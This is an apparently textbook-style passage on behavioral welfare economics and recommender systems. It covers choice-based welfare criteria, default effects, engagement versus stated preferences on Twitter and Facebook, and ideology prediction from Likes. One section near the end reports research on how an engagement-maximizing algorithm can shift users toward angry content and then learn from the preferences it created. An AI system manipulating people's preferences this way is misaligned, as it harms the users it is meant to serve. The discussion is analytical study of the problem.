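This ranking can't go in a circle. If it could, it would be useless for finding the best option. Suppose caged eggs ranked above barn eggs, barn above free-range, and free-range above caged, and Marta had to choose one box from a shelf with all three. She couldn't take the barn eggs, because caged eggs are available, or the free-range eggs, because barn eggs are available, or the caged eggs, because free-range eggs are available. But she has to take one, so the circle is impossible. The same argument rules out longer circles.

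The proof requires the economist to know what she would take from every finite set of options, including all three boxes together. Suppose she chooses as follows.

| Eggs on the shelf | Marta takes |
|---|---|
| Caged and barn | Caged |
| Barn and free-range | Barn |
| Caged and free-range | Free-range |
| All three | Caged |

Her choices from pairs go in a circle. She takes free-range eggs over caged eggs when offered only those two, but she takes caged eggs from the full shelf, so neither ranks above the other. Caged eggs still rank above barn eggs, and barn eggs above free-range. If we see only choices between two options, such as a rater's comparisons of chatbot answers, the ranking may go in a circle.

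The criterion also never implies that a person would have been better off with a different option from the same set, as long as the economist counts the situation in which she chose. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property ranks more pairs of options.

Many pairs remain unranked, however. Marta ordered caged eggs 70 times and free-range eggs 30 times, so neither ranks above the other, and the same would be true if she had bought free-range eggs only once. Going with the majority of her orders would require counting situations, and Bernheim and Rangel point out that there is no neutral way to do this, because one can always invent more variations of a frame. She may also choose best in a rare situation. For example, she might buy free-range eggs only on the few days when the app shows how the hens live.

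Conflicting choices can still support some conclusions. Suppose Marta will pay up to €0.50 extra for free-range eggs when the caged eggs are listed first, and up to €1.50 extra when the free-range eggs are listed first. At an extra €0.30, free-range eggs rank above caged eggs, because she would choose them in either order. At an extra €2, they rank below. Between €0.50 and €1.50, her choice depends on the order, so there is no ranking. This range would be narrower if list order influenced her less. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their criterion approaches ordinary revealed preference as the effects of frames shrink.

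### Leaving out suspect choices

An economist who defines welfare by choice can rank more options by leaving out some of the situations in which people chose. Suppose Marta always buys whichever eggs are listed first. Free-range eggs rank higher if the economist leaves out her purchases from when caged eggs were listed first, and caged eggs rank higher if he leaves out the rest. He can't tell from her purchases which ones to leave out.

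The economist might ask Marta which list she would rather choose from. Bernheim and Rangel reply that this is just another choice, with its own frame. The economist can let it settle the matter only if he has already decided that choices about choices count for more. He could ask her about that too, but then he would need a reason to trust that answer, and so on without end.

Their own proposal is to leave out situations in which the person misunderstood her options. For instance, suppose someone chooses x when she hears the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark for reading, we have a good reason to go by the first choice. But this reason comes from a fact about the room, which we couldn't have learned from her choices.

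In his 2016 paper, Bernheim gives a more exact definition of a mistake. In one example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but wrongly remembers bananas in the yellow box, so she takes that one. Her choice is a mistake if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with the information she had, and if she would have chosen differently without this error. The second condition is necessary because she might prefer pears to apples and would then have taken the yellow box anyway. An economist can apply the definition without knowing what Norma expected to find in the yellow box, as long as he knows she had forgotten the pears and would otherwise have taken the apples.

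What Norma says can be evidence of whether her choice was a mistake. If she opens the box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may only have changed her mind. But if she says she thought there were bananas in the box, she has identified the error herself.

Bernheim describes an experiment with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi that uses this idea. They asked people what they would pay for equivalent investments with simple and complicated descriptions. For example, $10 that grows by 6% a day for 15 days is worth almost exactly the same as a promise of $24 in 15 days. If a person offers different prices for the two and fails a test on compound interest, that is good reason to ignore her price for the complicated description and count her price for the simple one. A lesson on compound interest greatly improved people's understanding but, by this measure, did not make them better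 off overall.

The evidence for a mistake is often weaker. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price labels included sales tax than when the store added the tax at the register. They treated the purchases made without the tax on the label as mistakes. Bernheim objects that shoppers surveyed as they left the store knew about the tax. The new labels may have corrected an oversight or made people give more weight to a cost they already knew about.

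The same doubt would arise if Marta's app put a photograph of a battery cage next to the price and she switched to free-range eggs. If she hadn't known how caged hens live, we could discount her earlier orders. If she had known, and the photograph only made her care more for a moment, it isn't clear which orders to discount.

Some disputes about which choices to trust may have no factual answer. Many economists attribute choices made on the spot to impatience and put more trust in plans made in advance. Bernheim replies that one could just as well trust the choices made on the spot and blame people for overthinking the future. He suspects that some of his colleagues are successful workaholics who believe everyone else should be more like them.

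### Goldin and Reck's consistent choosers

To apply Bernheim and Rangel's criterion directly, an economist needs to know what the same person would choose in several frames, but most records cover each person in only one. Goldin and Reck worked out what economists can learn about a group from such records. Suppose a company randomly divides its new employees between two pension policies, and 80% enroll when enrollment is the default but only 50% do when they have to sign up.

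An employee who signs up has acted against the default, so she would presumably also stay in the plan if the company enrolled her. The 50% who sign up would therefore be in the plan under either policy. By the same reasoning, the 20% who opt out of automatic enrollment would stay out under either policy. The remaining 30% accept whichever default they are given.

| | Enrolls if she has to sign up | Stays out if she has to sign up |
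|---|---|---|
| Enrolls if enrollment is the default | 50% | 30% |
| Opts out if enrollment is the default | 0% | 20% |

So 70% of employees choose consistently, and about 71% of them (50/70) prefer enrollment. The other 30% may well have preferences, but these data don't reveal them.

The calculation depends on four assumptions. First, the default must affect only what people do, not what they want from the pension. A person who picks ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter isn't showing a framing effect, because the season changes how much she would enjoy each. Second, the employees under the two policies must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Third, people who would make the same choice under both policies must prefer what they choose. Fourth, the default must push everyone it affects in the same direction, which is why the table contains a zero.

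To see why the zero matters, suppose 20% of employees are contrarians who do the opposite of the default. Then the 50% who sign up consist of these contrarians and the 30% who would enroll under either policy, and everyone who opts out is a contrarian. Half of the employees follow the default, and nobody consistently refuses. The consistent choosers now all want the pension, but they make up only 30% of the workforce. The other 70% could all prefer to stay out, even though enrollment is at least 50% under either policy.

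For online traces, the assumption about consistent choosers seems the most doubtful. Marta might buy caged eggs wherever they appear in the list, and we would count her as preferring them. But if every version of the app hides the farming method behind a link, she may be making the same mistake every time. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method removes only errors caused by a frame for which the researcher has observed people's choices under more than one version.

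Their method also gives more information about a group than about most of its members. If the assumptions hold, an employee who opts out prefers to stay out. But 80% of employees remain in the plan by default, and only 62.5% of those (50 in 80) would have signed up themselves. Similarly, a user who unticks a preselected box gives much better evidence of what she wants than one who leaves it ticked.

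In the real pension data, 63.2% of employees chose consistently, and 77.7% of them preferred enrollment. Estimates for the whole workforce depend on further assumptions.

| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer enrollment |
|---|---|
| The four assumptions, but allowing contrarians | 35% to 100% |
| All four assumptions | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Also: among employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, those who follow the default have the same preferences as the others | 75.0% |
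| Instead: within such groups, people follow the default when the decision matters too little to them to be worth the effort | 69.2% |

Groups with more consistent choosers also contained more people who wanted the pension, so the 77.7% is probably too high for the workforce as a whole.

A second experiment could show what some of the people who follow the default want. In the privacy example, 40% of customers share their data when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out, so 75% choose consistently, and a little over half of those prefer to share. Now suppose that with a simpler privacy menu the two figures are 45% and 50%. Then 95% choose consistently. Of the additional 20% of customers, 5 percentage points consistently share and 15 consistently don't. So three quarters of the newly consistent customers want privacy, which the first experiment could not have shown. The calculation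 assumes that the menu doesn't change what people want and makes nobody less consistent.

### The dispute over purified preferences

Goldin and Reck's tools for studying the whole workforce assume that people who follow the default still prefer one of the options. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether such hidden preferences exist and how anyone could find them.

Kőszegi and Rabin point out in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that economists traditionally infer welfare from choices by assuming complete rationality. They want to replace this assumption with explicit theories of the mistakes people make. Under weak assumptions, for example, a person's bets reveal her beliefs, which an economist can compare with the facts. Suppose she is betting on repeated tosses of a fair coin and will pay less for a bet on heads after several heads in a row. If she cares only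 about the money, she must believe that tails has become more likely. The economist can then separate this false belief from her attitude to risk and work out what she would choose without the false belief.

The method works well for coins, but Bernheim doubts that it extends to cases where nobody knows the true probabilities. In one of his examples, Norma will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. Nobody can calculate her chance of passing, and she may value the money more if she fails. But suppose she remembers passing 70% of her science tests when she actually passed 90%, and after a reminder she will pay $80. If she has made no other factual errors, an economist can count the $80 and ignore the $60 without a complete theory of how she forms beliefs. This approach seems more practical for most traces, although it requires talking to the people who left them.

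Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more basic objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), and Sugden developed it further in a later book. Thoma (2021) sets out the argument in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. On Sugden's reading, many behavioral economists imagine that each person contains a rational agent with coherent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts her choices. They then try to purify the choices by removing the distortion. But suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at eye level and fruit when the fruit is. Psychologists can explain both choices by what caught her attention, without supposing that she had a capacity for consistent preferences which the placement of the food blocked.

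Sugden adds that even perfect reasoning might not make her consistent. She may have to choose between a snack that is healthy and tasty but expensive, one that is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and one that is cheap and healthy but bland. If she has no exact idea of how much taste is worth in health or money, a perfectly rational and well-informed version of her could still choose based on where the snacks sit on the shelf. Sugden therefore wants economists to stop ranking options on people's behalf and instead count additional options as an improvement, whatever people then choose.

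Thoma, a philosopher, accepts much of this criticism. If purified preferences are real mental states, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgment, which is hard to believe of people who show the Allais pattern, for instance. If purified preferences are only those a person would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. Thoma imagines that she would lose all desire to read if she knew everything in the public record. It doesn't follow that reading has no value to her now, when she doesn't know all that.

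She argues, however, that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion survives because it does not need purified preferences. On her interpretation, a person's interests consist in their desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. If a customer never takes licorice, wherever it is on the shelf, that is evidence that other snacks serve the customer's desires better. If the customer takes cake or fruit depending on the shelf, those desires may not determine which is better, or there may be too little evidence to call either choice a mistake. In both cases it is right to leave cake and fruit unranked.

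Thoma's defense relies on Bernheim's 2016 revision of his earlier views. Bernheim now thinks that "true preferences" are probably a fiction, because people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights may depend on the context. He keeps the same criterion but justifies it differently. With Rangel, he had treated choices as authoritative in themselves. He now argues that we should respect a person's judgment about the outcomes she cares about for their own sake, and her judgment about the means to them if she understands the facts. This brings him partway toward considered judgments, since he requires correct information but not reflection or impartiality.

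Thoma herself questions whether we should correct people's mistakes. If we defer to someone's goals out of respect for their autonomy, even when they are wrong about what is good for them, it isn't clear why we should overrule them about the means. A separate problem is how many frames an economist has to examine before concluding that a person never chooses something. Bernheim considers a man who never orders salad, and an economist who believes the man prefers salad but orders other food out of habit. If the man wouldn't order salad in any setting, Bernheim refuses to say that he would be better off with it. That seems reasonable, but someone who has only the man's restaurant bills has seen his choices in only a few of the many possible settings.

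### Comparing life with and without a choice

Even if Marta's choices agreed in every frame, they might not show whether she would be better off if somebody took the choice away. In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational people. Their extreme example is a person who always avoids a painful death when she has a choice, but who would like best of all to have a painful death imposed on her. Nobody would believe this of a real person, but her choices can't rule it out, because an outcome she chooses is not imposed on her.

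The egg ban raises the problem in a milder form, since Marta has only shopped where caged eggs were on sale. Under the ban, she might miss the cheap eggs, or she might be glad that she no longer has to choose every week between her budget and the hens. Bernheim discusses a dieter who hates turning down fattening dishes and lives in a town with one restaurant. The dieter's orders show what he picks from each day's menu, but not whether he would rather have a menu without temptations. An economist could run an experiment, or ask him how he feels on days with different menus and use the answers to predict which menu he would choose.

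Even when we know exactly what a person would choose, we sometimes can't say whether he is better off. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, imagine a man who pays $100 in extra tax for the victims of a flood. He would gladly have given the money, but he never hears about the flood and assumes that the government wasted his money. The tax has made him worse off if welfare consists in how a person feels, but better off if it consists in the world being as he wants it to be. Both views are compatible with his willingness to give, so we can't use his choices to decide between them.

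A person's choices can therefore show that one option is better for her than another by her own standards, if she understood both and never chose the second over the first in any situation we have reason to count. Those reasons have to come from something other than her choices, such as a test of what she knew or her own account of what she thought she was buying. Even a complete ranking of this kind would cover only Marta's own welfare, but the ban would also affect farmers, other shoppers and the hens.

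## Online behavior that people do not endorse

Video and social media platforms record users' engagement, such as clicks, viewing time and likes, and usually show them more of what they are likely to engage with. Even with perfect records, a company could misjudge what its users want, because people often do things in the moment that they would rather not be doing.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model of online viewing in which a platform's only goal is its users' well-being, yet it still serves them badly. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl, when he is hoping she will take it away. If he had finished a bowl of salad, he might well want more.

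### Why longer viewing can mean less value

The model divides a user into two systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and weighs the time against other things the user could do. Each video has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue.

Videos have an average value of v to system 2 until it is satisfied, and no value after that. After each video, there is a probability q that system 2 is not yet satisfied. For every video watched, including those with no value, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.

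On average, the user watches 1/(1 − q) videos that system 2 wants, then another p/(1 − p) because system 1 keeps going. This gives

average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile.

Suppose Marta watches short cooking videos that are worth 3 to her while she is interested, and her time is worth 1 per video.

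| Feed | p | Videos she wants | Videos she watches after that | Average session | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| D | 0.92 | 5 | 11.5, if she came | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |

If the platform moves from feed A to feed C, Marta's sessions nearly triple in length while their value to her falls by 90%. With feed D, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away, so she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

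Feeds C and E have the same distribution of session lengths, with an average of 14 videos, because swapping the values of p and q doesn't affect the total. The platform therefore couldn't tell from a complete log of session lengths whether Marta is getting a value of 1 or 16.

A feed can also waste her time without tempting her. If she needs 20 videos worth 1.2 each to learn what five good ones would have taught her, her sessions are four times as long as on feed A and worth 4 instead of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, when the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it is either harder to stop watching or holds her interest for longer with less value per item.

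Engagement can be a reasonable guide to value. Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, so viewing time and value may rise together up to a point. If nothing on the platform is very hard to stop watching and everything is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value. To check this, a platform could ask users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. It could also look at how many people come back, since in the model, system 2 decides whether to return.

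All of this treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, which behavior alone can't establish. Bernheim's doubts about trusting plans over choices made on the spot apply here too. The model shows that engagement can mislead, but we need evidence from actual users to know whether this happens in practice.

### What people engage with and what they want to see

In February 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of what 806 American users thought of this ranking. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated each tweet in random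 order, including on how angry its author seemed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings usually vary.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
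| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so their engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen without it. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking, so the company could not have detected this dissatisfaction from time spent.

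Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, then took the ten highest-scoring of each user's roughly twenty tweets. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's selection, but almost entirely because the ranking removed tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

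Ranking by stated preference could therefore leave people with even less exposure to opposing views, though this may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side. They had only twenty tweets per user to choose from, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets might find polite tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read.

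One explanation for the gap between engagement and stated preference is the speed at which people choose. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that people are more prejudiced when they choose quickly, and that an algorithm trained on quick choices learns prejudices its users don't want. In their first laboratory experiment, 981 people each chose four movies from a list recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested a race and gender, so the name carried no information about the movie. Some people had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock.

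People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender's name suggested somebody from their own group, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. For people in a hurry, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one recommendation algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked recommendations from a person's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, compared with about one place for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favoritism in their choices under either condition, but the algorithms trained on those choices still favored the men's own group, and the bias was larger in the algorithm trained on hurried choices. An algorithm averages over many similar choices, so it can pick up a bias too small to detect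 in the raw data.

Agan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They asked 662 American users to rate posts in their News Feed from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely wanted to see). Among posts a user rated equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. In a group of 104 users, the researchers could compare ratings with recent behavior.

| Ten posts | Share by friends of the user's own race |
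|---|---|
| Those the user rated highest | 44.7% |
| Those at the top of the News Feed | 50.5% |
| Those the user had most recently reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

Facebook's suggestions of new friends showed no detectable bias of this kind, and users reported thinking more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to look at. An audit of 200 users in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims, gave similar results. The comparison between friend suggestions and posts is only suggestive, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways. The researchers also asked users how familiar a suggested friend was, rather than whether they wanted to add that person.

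The two audits suggest that slower judgment has different effects on different biases. Facebook users' ratings showed little preference for their own race or religion, but Twitter users' ratings favored their own political side more than the engagement ranking did. People may think it is justified to favor their political allies but be embarrassed to find that they skip posts by friends of another race. If so, asking users what they want will correct some biases and strengthen others.

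### Paying for less

People may also not endorse what they do online because they lack self-control. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults (*Digital addiction*, 2026). All participants installed an Android app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a feature for setting time limits on their own use of each app. Limits took effect the next day, and the phone blocked an app once its time ran out.

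About 89% of the group set a limit, though they were neither required nor paid to. Over twelve weeks, the group's average use was 22 minutes a day (16%) lower than that of people without the feature. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. This is hard to explain if people always want to be watching whatever they watch, because they would then have no reason to pay for a tool that stops them.

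In a second part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group. So use today seems to increase use tomorrow, as with other habits.

By combining these results with an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day on average. But the figure was under ten minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%, so a platform that subtracted 31% from everybody's viewing time would be wrong about most people.

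The estimate is uncertain for other reasons too. The participants volunteered through Facebook advertisements, the researchers guided them through setting their limits, and short videos have become far more popular since 2020. People who overuse these apps may still be better off with them, since someone can watch for an hour longer than she intended and still value the first hour highly. Paying people to use social media less improved their reported well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they concentrated better. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant.

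### Feeds ranked by something else

Platforms have started to ask users more directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company asked Facebook users how well a video matched their interests. Judged by the users' answers, Meta's earlier rules for identifying true interests had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the matches they found were wrong.

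*CLEAR* (2026) examined Instagram videos that were recommended because they matched an interest the viewer had declared. Viewers liked 11.55% of these videos, compared with 9.90% of other recommended videos. The ratio of positive to negative feedback given through Instagram's content controls was also higher for the matched videos, at 6.44 compared with 2.95. Yet viewers spent 10% less time on each matched video and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds. The comparison wasn't randomized, and the matched videos may have differed in other ways, such as length. Even so, an algorithm trained on these viewers' likes would have favored the matched videos, while one trained on their viewing time would have favored the others.

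Other researchers have re-ranked feeds by their own standards. The largest such experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up, a second also moved insults and moral outrage down, and a third added news from reliable sources. The other two replaced some political posts, one with posts that a language model predicted would interest both Republicans and Democrats, and the other with posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

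Across all five feeds, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This change is small but close to the 2.1 points that Stray and colleagues report for an earlier experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which changed how many hostile partisan posts people saw on X. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. X's own ranking was apparently not the best one for keeping these users on the site, at least on the desktop computers that the experiment covered.

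Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the new feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the feeds with added news and with posts that contradicted stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that unpleasant news and challenges to people's beliefs may have played a part. A designer who stops ranking posts by engagement must therefore still decide whether to rank them by what users say they want or by what seems good for society, and these can conflict.

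### Preferences shaped by the available options

So far, the user's behavior has conflicted with something else she wants or says. Her behavior can also agree with what she wants or says because both have adapted to her circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when a person stops wanting what she can't have, through a process she neither chooses nor notices.

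If Marta could never afford free-range eggs, she might come to think that they taste no better and that the hens hardly matter. Her purchases would match her survey answers, and she would feel no temptation, so we would find nothing wrong using the two-system model. We might suspect adaptation if she got a better job and soon began to care about the hens again, but we couldn't predict that change from her earlier records.

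Elster did not object to every adjustment of this kind. A person may deliberately learn to value what she has, as some philosophers recommend, and remain in charge of her own wants. He objected to judging a society by how well it satisfies wants that it may have produced by limiting what people could hope for. Reflection can also fail here, since Marta might think about the eggs for a long time without noticing how her budget had influenced her views.

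A recommendation system can create such preferences and then learn from them. Suppose Marta would give a cooking feed 6 units of engagement every week. She would give angry political videos only 2 units in the first week, but 9 in every later week, once she was used to them. Over ten weeks, the cooking feed would get 60 units and the angry videos 83. An algorithm that maximizes the ten-week total will choose the angry videos, even if nobody at the company intends to change Marta. By the end, her viewing history will be strong evidence that she likes angry videos.

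*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, shows that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing people in ways they don't want. Planning only one week ahead would prevent this in Marta's case, because 6 is more than 2, but in general a shorter horizon is only a partial solution. It is also unclear whether to count Marta's preferences from before the change or after it. The paper compares eight ways of answering this question and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

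A field experiment on a large short-video platform shows that a system can learn from behavior it caused. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted these videos in the feeds of randomly selected users. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75%. The ranking algorithm learned from these users' reactions to the videos and began to recommend more related content, and the increase in use lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

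Luo and colleagues think that some users already liked celebrity videos, but that the algorithm had shown them too few to learn this until the campaign corrected the problem. They may be right, in which case the platform's earlier records understated what these people enjoyed. But the data would look much the same if the campaign had merely kept tired people awake more effectively. The platform had set out to reduce late-night viewing, but its algorithm counted the increase as a success.

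Ranking can also affect political opinions, although the evidence is mixed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. Where such effects occur, anyone who later infers people's politics from their activity on the platform is partly measuring the platform's influence.

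### Whether people only say that they dislike it

Someone who trusts behavior can reply that this argument gives too much credit to what people say. Few people like to admit that they enjoy outrage or spend their evenings watching cooking videos. They may tell a researcher that they want serious news and less screen time because those answers sound better. On this view, Marta's viewing history accurately shows what she wants, and she complains about it to make a better impression.

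The evidence does not fit very well with the idea that users answered survey questions to look tolerant, though that is a reasonable suspicion about any single answer. Agan and colleagues never told their Facebook users that the study was about race, and when they asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, nobody mentioned race or bias. To hide a preference for their own race, users would have had to keep count of their ratings across dozens of posts. The Twitter users were not especially concerned with looking tolerant, since the feed built from their answers contained about as many attacks on their political opponents as before.

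The time limits are even harder to dismiss, because setting one is also behavior. A person who does so gives up access to an app she may want to use later that day. If watching for an extra hour reveals a preference, paying for a tool that prevents it does too.

Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, more directly tested the self-presentation theory, which holds that the pages people follow show what they really like. They recruited more than 3,000 American Facebook users, who followed news pages that were on average more partisan and less reliable than they said they wanted. They gave some of these users a simple menu for following and unfollowing news pages, without any new information or payment for using it. In this group, 71% changed at least one page, and the changes brought their selection closer to what they had said they wanted. Another group received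 information about the reliability of news pages but no menu, and did not detectably change what they followed.

People might still have changed their pages to impress the researchers, who could see the results. To test this, the researchers had another group withdraw access to their Facebook pages before receiving the menu and information about reliability. The researchers waited four weeks before asking permission to see what these people had followed. The effects were similar to those in a group that received the same menu and information while the researchers could watch. The changes also lasted for the four weeks. Among people who let the researchers track their browsing, following a page through the menu more than doubled the chance that they visited it in the following month.

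Most of these people had apparently kept their old pages because they never got around to choosing others. Braghieri and colleagues found that the users had made their selections largely from friends' suggestions and platform prompts. The old pages were a poor record of what the users wanted, even though they could have changed them at any time.

The suspicion may be correct about some people, but others are content with what they do and have nothing to hide. In the phone experiment, about 42% of participants expressed no wish to change how much they used their phones. Viewing time may be a fair guide to how much these people want to watch, but viewing records alone don't identify them.

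## Predicting ideology from likes, forums and purchases

A researcher can predict Marta's politics from her online history if people with similar histories mostly hold the same political views. He doesn't need to know whether she enjoys what she watches or wishes she could stop. He can also check his predictions, which is hard to do when inferring what someone really wants. He asks some people about their ideology, looks for patterns in their traces, and tests the patterns on other people whose ideology he knows.

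### From a table of likes to a probability

The best-known example of the method is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). The researchers studied 58,466 American volunteers on Facebook, where people can "like" the page of a musician, a brand or a politician. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 if the person had liked the item and a 0 if not. The average person had 170 Likes, so about 99.7% of the entries were zeros.

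It is hard to learn much from so many nearly empty columns. The researchers therefore compressed the table with singular value decomposition, which replaces the columns with a much smaller number of components. Each component is a weighted combination of pages that tend to have the same fans. In symbols, the method approximates the table X by a product of three smaller tables:

X ≈ U × Σ × Vᵀ.

Vᵀ contains the weight of each page in each component, Σ measures how much of the table's variation each component accounts for, and U contains each person's position on the components. Kosinski and his co-authors kept 100 components for most of their predictions.

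Suppose five people can like four pages, two about cooking and two about cars. Three people like both cooking pages, and the other two like both car pages. From the likes alone, without being given the pages' topics, the method finds one component for cooking and one for cars, each with a weight of 0.71 on its two pages. Somebody who likes both cooking pages scores 1.41 on the first component and 0 on the second. Marta, who isn't one of the five, likes only one of the cooking pages, so she scores 0.71 and 0.

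The next step is logistic regression, which turns these scores into a probability. With two components, c₁ and c₂, the formula is

P(left-wing) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a + b₁ × c₁ + b₂ × c₂))].

The computer finds the numbers a, b₁ and b₂ that make the known ideologies of the people in the table as probable as possible. If these numbers are −0.2, 1 and −1.5, Marta has a 62% probability of being left-wing. The formula is the same as the noisy-choice rule for two options, except that the quantity inside it is not a utility. The positive weight on cooking means only that people who liked cooking pages were more often left-wing than others with the same score for cars.

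With so many pages, some patterns will fit the people in the table by chance, so the researchers have to test the model on people whose data wasn't used to fit it. Kosinski and his co-authors divided their sample into ten parts, fitted the model to nine and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this until they had tested the model on every part.

### Accuracy, baselines and AUC

Accuracy is the share of people the model puts in the right group. It means little without a baseline, usually the accuracy of always guessing the largest group. Researchers also report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random member of the group it is trying to identify than to a random member of the other group. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

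AUC and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a test includes eight Democrats and two Republicans, and the model gives each Democrat a 70% probability of being a Democrat and each Republican a 60% probability of being one. Its AUC is 100%, because every Democrat scores above every Republican. But if the cutoff is 50%, the model labels all ten people Democrats, so its accuracy is 80%, no better than the baseline. Raising the cutoff to 65% would fix this example. In real data, the two groups' scores overlap, so every cutoff puts some people in the wrong group.

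Kosinski and colleagues distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an AUC of 0.85. Their abstract describes this as telling them apart "in 85% of cases", but each case is a pair of people, one from each party. Picking the Democrat from a pair is easier than classifying one person alone. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to an accuracy of about 77%. In this sample, however, liberals made up 65% of the 9,752 people with known political views, so always guessing "liberal" would have been right 65% of the time. The table of Likes also included openly political pages, such as Barack Obama's.

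### A worked example from Reddit

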